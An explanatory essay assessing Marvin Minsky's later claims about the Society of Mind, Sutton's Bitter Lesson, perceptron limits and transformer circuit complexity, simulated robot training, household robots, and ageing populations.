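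In *Why the Society of Mind is crucial for understanding*, Minsky compares the mind to an animal's body. The liver, lungs and heart each do a particular job, and together they keep the animal alive without any separate "survival instinct". In *The St. Thomas Common Sense Symposium*, Minsky, Singh and Sloman (2004) turned the idea into a research programme. They wanted a machine with several ways to represent knowledge, several to draw inferences and several to learn.

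The theory remained vague about its parts, and nobody had a list of them. Minsky speaks of 20 or 30 strategies in one clip and a dozen or a hundred ways of thinking in another. In Web of Stories' *The impact of the Society of Mind*, the figure is "a couple of hundred different pieces of machinery". In *Examining the Society of Mind*, Singh (2003) wrote of thousands of specialized subsystems in the brain. These figures may count different things.

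Minsky also had no machine to show. In the clip on teaching, he says he had stopped building robots and spent most of his years at MIT's Media Lab on "hundreds of small theories", while his students wrote essays and did thought experiments. He had always relied on partners. In Web of Stories' *Collaborations in my career*, he describes how he, McCarthy, Papert and later Winston could settle things in a few words. In *Working with Push Singh*, Minsky (2011) says that the sudden death of Singh, a "great programmer" who helped him develop the later theories, left him without any major collaborator. This is probably part of why so few people followed him, since he could offer students only a book, while those who joined one of the fads got a working program to improve.

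### Sutton's opposite conclusion

Minsky's explanations also leave out computing power. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn from rewards, considers it decisive. Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that can use ever more computation win in the long run. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it would have doubled about 22 times in the 45 years from Minsky's 1967 forecast to the Toronto result, increasing by a factor of roughly four million.

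Sutton's evidence is a pattern he finds in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their knowledge of the subject into a program, and it improves for a while. Then progress levels off, and a program that relies on large-scale search or learning overtakes it. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, for example, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

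Minsky and Sutton both thought that the mind was too complicated for a simple theory. Minsky concluded that researchers should work out its many methods and how to manage them, while Sutton wanted them to build only the "meta-methods" that let a machine discover the complexity for itself. Sutton warned that programs modelled on "how we think we think" eventually fail, and Minsky was proposing something close to such a program.

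So far, the evidence favours Sutton. Tens of thousands of people worked on one family of methods and produced language models that can answer Minsky's questions about string and umbrellas. Minsky was wrong about at least this group when he said single-method researchers were "wasting their time". Sutton's pattern has limits, though, because it is easy to tell whether the program succeeded in all four of his examples, and common sense is harder to score. His argument also concerns how a machine should acquire its abilities, so it does not rule out that a successful machine will turn out to contain many methods and something that chooses among them. Minsky allowed in the NOVA interview that someone might eventually put the separately improved methods together.

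### Societies of models

Engineers now combine methods. A typical AI agent is a language model that can run searches, write and execute programs, and pass parts of a job to other models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives reasons for using several agents together that Minsky would have recognized: one agent can specialize in code and another in checking facts, and a second agent can catch the first one's errors.

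Several recent papers connect this work with Minsky by name. In *A Concurrent Modular Agent*, Maruyama, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) built an agent from modules that run at the same time, exchange messages and share a record of the situation. They call it a practical realization of the Society of Mind. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) matches the six layers of thinking from *The Emotion Machine* to operations in a computer memory. The lowest two layers, instinctive and learned reactions, are single look-ups, and deliberation is a chain of them. The top two, in which a mind judges its own thinking, are beyond the paper's scope, which leaves out much of the management that Minsky wanted.

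The most detailed evidence comes from inside single models. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) used 8,262 problems to compare DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. After allowing for length, R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely to include questions that it then answered, and 21 points more likely to include a change of perspective. In a smaller model, strengthening an internal feature associated with exclamations such as "Oh!" raised accuracy on a number puzzle from 27.1% to 54.8%.

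That experiment does not prove that internal debate improves reasoning, because, as *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* points out, the feature might affect debate and reasoning separately. A training experiment is more persuasive. Kim and colleagues gave some small models examples of dialogue about the puzzle, others examples of monologue and others neither, then trained them all to solve it. After 40 steps, the dialogue group scored 38%, the monologue group 28% and the group with neither 6%. In one of the two model families, the dialogue and monologue groups ended up almost level, so there the dialogue mainly sped up learning.

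These results partly support both Minsky and Sutton. Competing points of view seem to help a machine reason, as Minsky expected. But nobody designed them, and small models developed the same conversational habits when the researchers rewarded them only for correct, properly formatted answers, which is how Sutton thought such structure should arise.

The agents in these societies are also far more capable than Minsky's. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) credits language models with breathing "new life into Minsky's vision" because the agents are now "genuine reasoners". Minsky's agents were supposed to be too simple to reason. He wanted to explain how intelligence could come from parts that had none, whereas language models can already hold a conversation.

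## Minsky's technical claims about neural networks and robots

Minsky also said that neural network researchers had ignored a mathematical limit on their machines, and that roboticists had lost time by building robots instead of simulating them. The limit is probably real, but nobody has proved it in the form he gave, and he was wrong that researchers had stopped studying it. Simulation has become a standard way to teach robots to walk, though it helps less with the household chores he had in mind.

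### What a single unit cannot compute

In *My work with Seymour Papert on neural networks*, Minsky recalls meeting Papert in England, where both presented almost the same theory of how a network could learn by strengthening some of its connections. They spent 10 or 15 years finding out what such networks could learn, and found "all sorts of interesting and useful things". But in *The problem with perceptrons*, he says the networks could not learn to count the objects in a picture. He says counting requires "internal loops", which a feedforward network lacks because its signals only pass from one layer to the next.

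A perceptron adds up weighted evidence and answers yes if the total passes a threshold. The simplest task that defeats a single unit of this kind is exclusive-or (XOR), which means answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a unit with weights a and b and threshold θ could do it. With 1 for on and 0 for off, the four possible inputs would require:

- neither on: 0 ≤ θ
- only the first on: a > θ
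- only the second on: b > θ
- both on: a + b ≤ θ

Adding the two middle lines gives a + b > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so a + b > θ, which contradicts the last line.

Adding a layer between input and output, called a hidden layer, solves the problem. One hidden unit can fire when x + y > 0.5 and another when x + y > 1.5. The output unit subtracts the second signal from the first and returns yes if the result is above 0.5.

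| x | y | Fires above 0.5 | Fires above 1.5 | Difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Papert published the main proofs in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967), before the 1969 book *Perceptrons* made the general results famous. Their perceptron has a layer of fixed detectors, each of which takes some points of a picture as input and outputs yes or no. A single output unit then weighs these outputs. They defined the order of a task as the smallest k such that detectors with at most k input points each are enough for the task. XOR has order 2.

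Their theorem on parity concerns whether the number of black points is odd. Shuffling the points does not change the answer, so averaging the weights over every possible shuffle still gives a working perceptron. Its total is then a polynomial in m, the number of black points, of degree at most k, where k is the largest number of points any detector takes as input. As m rises from 0 to n, the number of points in the picture, the correct answer changes n times. A polynomial of degree k can change sign at most k times, so k must be at least n, and some detector must take every point as input. University course notes titled *Minsky and Papert’s Analysis* call this the most important result in the book.

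Even with such a detector, the weights become impractically large. If the totals for odd and even pictures must differ by more than 2, a detector that covers 20 points needs a weight of over a million.

Connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece, is also beyond any fixed order. Minsky and Papert imagined a picture with every odd row filled in and a few points in the rows between left either black or white. The figure is connected only if each in-between row has at least one black point bridging the filled rows. By a similar argument about polynomials, a picture with 21 rows of 400 squares requires detectors that cover at least 10 points, and the number grows with the picture.

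Counting points, however, is easy. A perceptron of order 2 can tell whether a picture contains exactly M black points, because −(m − M)², where m is the number of black points, reaches zero only when m = M, and computing m² requires only pairs of points. Minsky's claim in the clip is therefore true of objects of arbitrary shape but not of individual points.

These theorems cover machines with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert showed in the same paper that a network with a hidden layer solves parity "neatly", using about one hidden unit per point. They were "quite certain" that such a network still could not handle connectedness in practice, but they called this a conjecture and admitted that they did not understand these machines very well. In 2011 Minsky did not clearly separate what they had proved from what they suspected.

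### The "false rumor"

Minsky says a rumour spread that "reinforcing the machine in a slightly different way" would overcome the limits. He almost certainly means backpropagation, the training method popularized in 1986. It runs an example through the network, measures the error at the output, and works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. This requires units that respond smoothly, since a sharp threshold doesn't indicate which way to adjust the weights.

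Minsky is right that a new training rule cannot help a single-layer perceptron, because the original rule already finds suitable weights whenever they exist. But the researchers of the 1980s had also added hidden layers, and backpropagation gave them a practical way to train those layers. That removed the obstacle for XOR and parity, but it did not settle the question about objects, because no training method can find weights that do not exist.

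Papert was more willing to concede the point. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), he wrote that the book was misleading where it suggested that one-layer networks were the heart of the subject. He described a network with a hidden layer that learned XOR after 2,232 training cycles, and asked whether one should be impressed that it learned at all or that it learned so slowly. He also warned that networks "scale very badly", but he was mistaken, since enlarging them has produced most of the progress since 2012.

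Papert admitted to "some hostility" behind the research, partly because he thought neural networks were wasting money and effort. Olazaran (1991) writes in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that the controversy was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s. In his *Foreword* to a reissue of *Perceptrons*, Bottou (2017) thinks the question to ask is what Minsky and Papert understood that later researchers missed, not whether the book killed the field.

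### Networks of fixed depth

They understood that some tasks seem to need many steps in sequence. The modern version of their question concerns TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of threshold-like gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, when the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length.

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are subject to this limit. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) restates a 2023 theorem by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal: a circuit in TC⁰ can reproduce a single pass through a transformer of fixed depth if the transformer's numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. TC⁰ still includes parity, and *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) lists multiplication, division and sorting among its problems.

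Keeping track of a changing situation appears to be harder. If someone swaps five cups around many times, working out where each cup ends up is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class that allows circuit depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most theorists believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. If so, no fixed-depth transformer can track five cups through arbitrarily long shuffles in a single pass, though a shallow circuit can track four.

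Counting objects is at least as hard as following the cups. Theorists have shown that deciding whether a path crosses a maze is as hard as any problem in NC¹, and a machine that counts objects could decide this. If the two ends of the maze are joined outside the picture, the number of objects falls only when no path already connects them. So if the two classes differ, Minsky was right about feedforward networks of fixed depth and reasonable size. The limit on network size matters because a two-layer network can handle pictures of any given size if it has one unit for every acceptable picture, but the number of units soon becomes astronomical as the pictures get larger.

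Minsky was still wrong that counting strictly requires loops. Extra layers also work, and doubling the number of points in the picture adds only a fixed number of layers. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) notes that a transformer can test whether a graph is connected if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input size.

Language models now have something close to a loop, because when a model writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, each word becomes part of the input to its next pass. According to *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026), a chain whose length grows as a power of the input length lets a transformer solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) states that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical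 model of a computer, if the chain's length is unlimited.

Minsky and Papert's 1967 paper contains a step-by-step method that shows why this helps. The program scans the picture point by point and, when it meets an edge, follows the outline. If it returns to its starting place without touching any point it scanned earlier, it has found a new object and adds one to the count. It needs to remember only two positions and the running total, which a language model could write down as it goes. However, the theorems guarantee only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

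### Whether the study of limits stopped

Minsky says there "hasn't been any further progress" on the limits of many-layered networks without loops. This was untrue long before 2011. In the early 1980s, theorists proved that fixed-depth circuits of AND and OR gates cannot compute parity without an enormous number of gates. In 1987 a group led by András Hajnal found a function that three layers of majority gates compute easily but two layers can compute only with exponentially many gates. Minsky may have missed this work because it was done in theoretical computer science. Few neural-network researchers of the time followed it, so his complaint about them has some basis.

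Research on threshold functions continues. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ◦ THR and THR ◦ THR* (Nag, 2026) proves that a certain problem requires nearly n³ connections in a two-layer threshold circuit with n inputs, raising the lower bound from about n<sup>2.5</sup>. AI has also contributed results, including some in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) on polynomial threshold functions, the functions that Minsky and Papert's order-limited perceptrons compute.

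Nobody has proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, although AI systems settled some related questions in November 2026. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP. This means a formula called the permanent, unlike the similar-looking determinant, has no small circuit built from addition and multiplication. The result does not separate TC⁰ from NC¹, because it concerns algebraic circuits of any depth.

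OpenAI also found the exact exponent for matrix multiplication, 9/4. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes another result from the same paper, on how much computation it takes to check a list for repeats. This result does not answer Minsky's question either, because a shallow circuit can check for repeats by comparing every pair.

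### Successes for the wrong reason

Minsky also warned that perceptrons can learn to separate examples by irrelevant features, and this warning has held up better than his account of the history. In *Embarrassing mistakes in perceptron research*, he describes a friend in Italy who trained a perceptron to tell scores of Bach chorales from scores of chorales by conservatory students. Minsky looked through the pages and saw that the two sets ended with different kinds of notes in one corner. His friend checked and found that the perceptron had been using that corner. In another story, a perceptron perfectly separated photographs of forests with and without camouflaged tanks, but its builders then discovered that one roll of film was darker.

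The Bach story is better evidence because Minsky took part in it. The tank story circulates in many incompatible versions, and no published experiment matches it. The problem is still real, and researchers now call it shortcut learning. For example, a network trained on hospital X-rays may learn to recognize the hospital instead of the disease.

Minsky thought researchers hid too many of their failures. In *Why we should publish failures in AI research*, he imagines a machine that sees 4,000 pictures of cats and dogs and does little better than chance. He says a physicist can win a Nobel Prize for showing that an old theory is wrong, but an AI researcher who publishes a failure might lose a sponsor. His example was soon out of date, because the winning network in a public contest that ended in early 2014 told cats from dogs with almost 99 per cent accuracy.

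### Simulated and physical robots

In the Web of Stories clip that contains his string example, Minsky advises roboticists to use stick figures on a screen. He says a robotics laboratory usually has one or two machines that work for three hours a day, so one student at a time does an experiment that takes six weeks instead of five minutes. A single computer, he says, could let 20 students work with simulated robots.

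The arithmetic has turned out even better than Minsky expected. In 2021, researchers at ETH Zurich and the chipmaker Nvidia trained a four-legged robot to walk by running thousands of simulated copies at once on one graphics processor. It learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about 20. The usual method rewards the simulated robot for moving well while varying its weight, the friction of the floor and other conditions. A controller that works under all these variations has a good chance of working on the real robot too.

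Stick figures would not have been enough, though, because the simulation has to model forces and contact accurately. Rodney Brooks, Minsky's colleague at MIT, warned in the early 1990s that programs developed on simulated robots might fail completely on real ones. MIT had already tried the idea with Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, finished around 1970. It moved simulated blocks on command, but nobody managed to extend it to the everyday world. The robotic vacuum cleaners that Minsky calls "pretty good" in his last clip owe much to Brooks, who co-founded the company that made the Roomba.

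The difficulty is clearer with hands than with legs. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's Cube using the equivalent of thousands of years of simulated practice, but the real hand solved the hardest scrambles only about 20 per cent of the time. Cloth is even harder to simulate because it can fold in countless ways, and the folds hide parts of it. Many companies therefore collect real examples of chores by having people steer robots through them.

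### Beds and pillowcases

In 2011 Minsky said that no machine could make a bed, and that he didn't think any robot had ever put a pillow into a pillowcase. He thought everyone would probably lose a contest at such tasks.

Robots have since become better at making beds. In 2018, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, taught two kinds of robot where to grasp and pull a blanket on a quarter-scale bed. The blanket covered 92 per cent of the bed on average, against 95 per cent when a person chose where to pull. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested a model called π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data. The chores included straightening the covers and putting pillows in place. People had steered robots to provide the training examples, but the robot worked without an operator in the tests. The scoring gave credit for completed steps, so the robot could score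 well without finishing every bed.

These results do not show whether a robot can pass the pillowcase test. To pass, it has to find the opening in a crumpled case, hold it open and push in a pillow that bends and catches on the fabric. A video of one success would be weak evidence, because it would not show how many attempts failed or whether a person was controlling the robot. When 1X began taking orders for its household robot NEO in October 2025, it said that human operators could remotely guide the robot through chores it had not learned. A convincing test would use unfamiliar pillows and cases, count every attempt and allow no remote help.

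### Older people and a warmer world

Minsky wanted such robots because he expected a shortage of young people. In *Consequences of a larger population and longer life*, he imagines a world perhaps 50 years away in which people live to 150 and the population has stopped growing. He says there would be "virtually no really young people" to do the work, and hopes nursing robots would let rich countries manage without "excessive immigration".

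His arithmetic exaggerates the problem. If births held steady and everyone lived to exactly 150, people under 20 would still make up 13 per cent of the population, about half their share in a world where everyone lived to 75. A lifespan of 150 is also far beyond what his own figures support. At the rate he gives in *Will humans live longer and longer?*, three months a year, lifespans would grow by only twelve and a half years over the next 50. He recalls two or three people reaching 123, but the longest confirmed life is 122 years.

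Minsky's figure of "three or four billion older people", from his last clip, is high but not absurd. The United Nations' 2024 projections put the number of people aged 65 or over at 2.2 billion by the late 2070s, and counting from 60 would bring the total closer to his. But his figure conflicts with his own suggestion, two clips earlier, of reducing the whole population to "a couple of billion". The UN expects the world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

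The claim that help is needed is easier to defend than the numbers. The World Health Organization estimated a global shortage of 5.8 million nurses in 2023. Caring for people at home involves many of the chores that are hardest for robots.

Minsky was gloomier about the climate. In *'The current climate crisis clouds visions of the future'*, he expected the world to pass "some critical point" within 50 years, with rising seas, worse weather and less food, and found it hard to imagine the future clearly. The seas are rising and heat waves have become more frequent, as he expected. World food production has so far kept growing, although warming has slowed the growth of farm yields. He wanted more basic research so that people could better predict and fix these changes.
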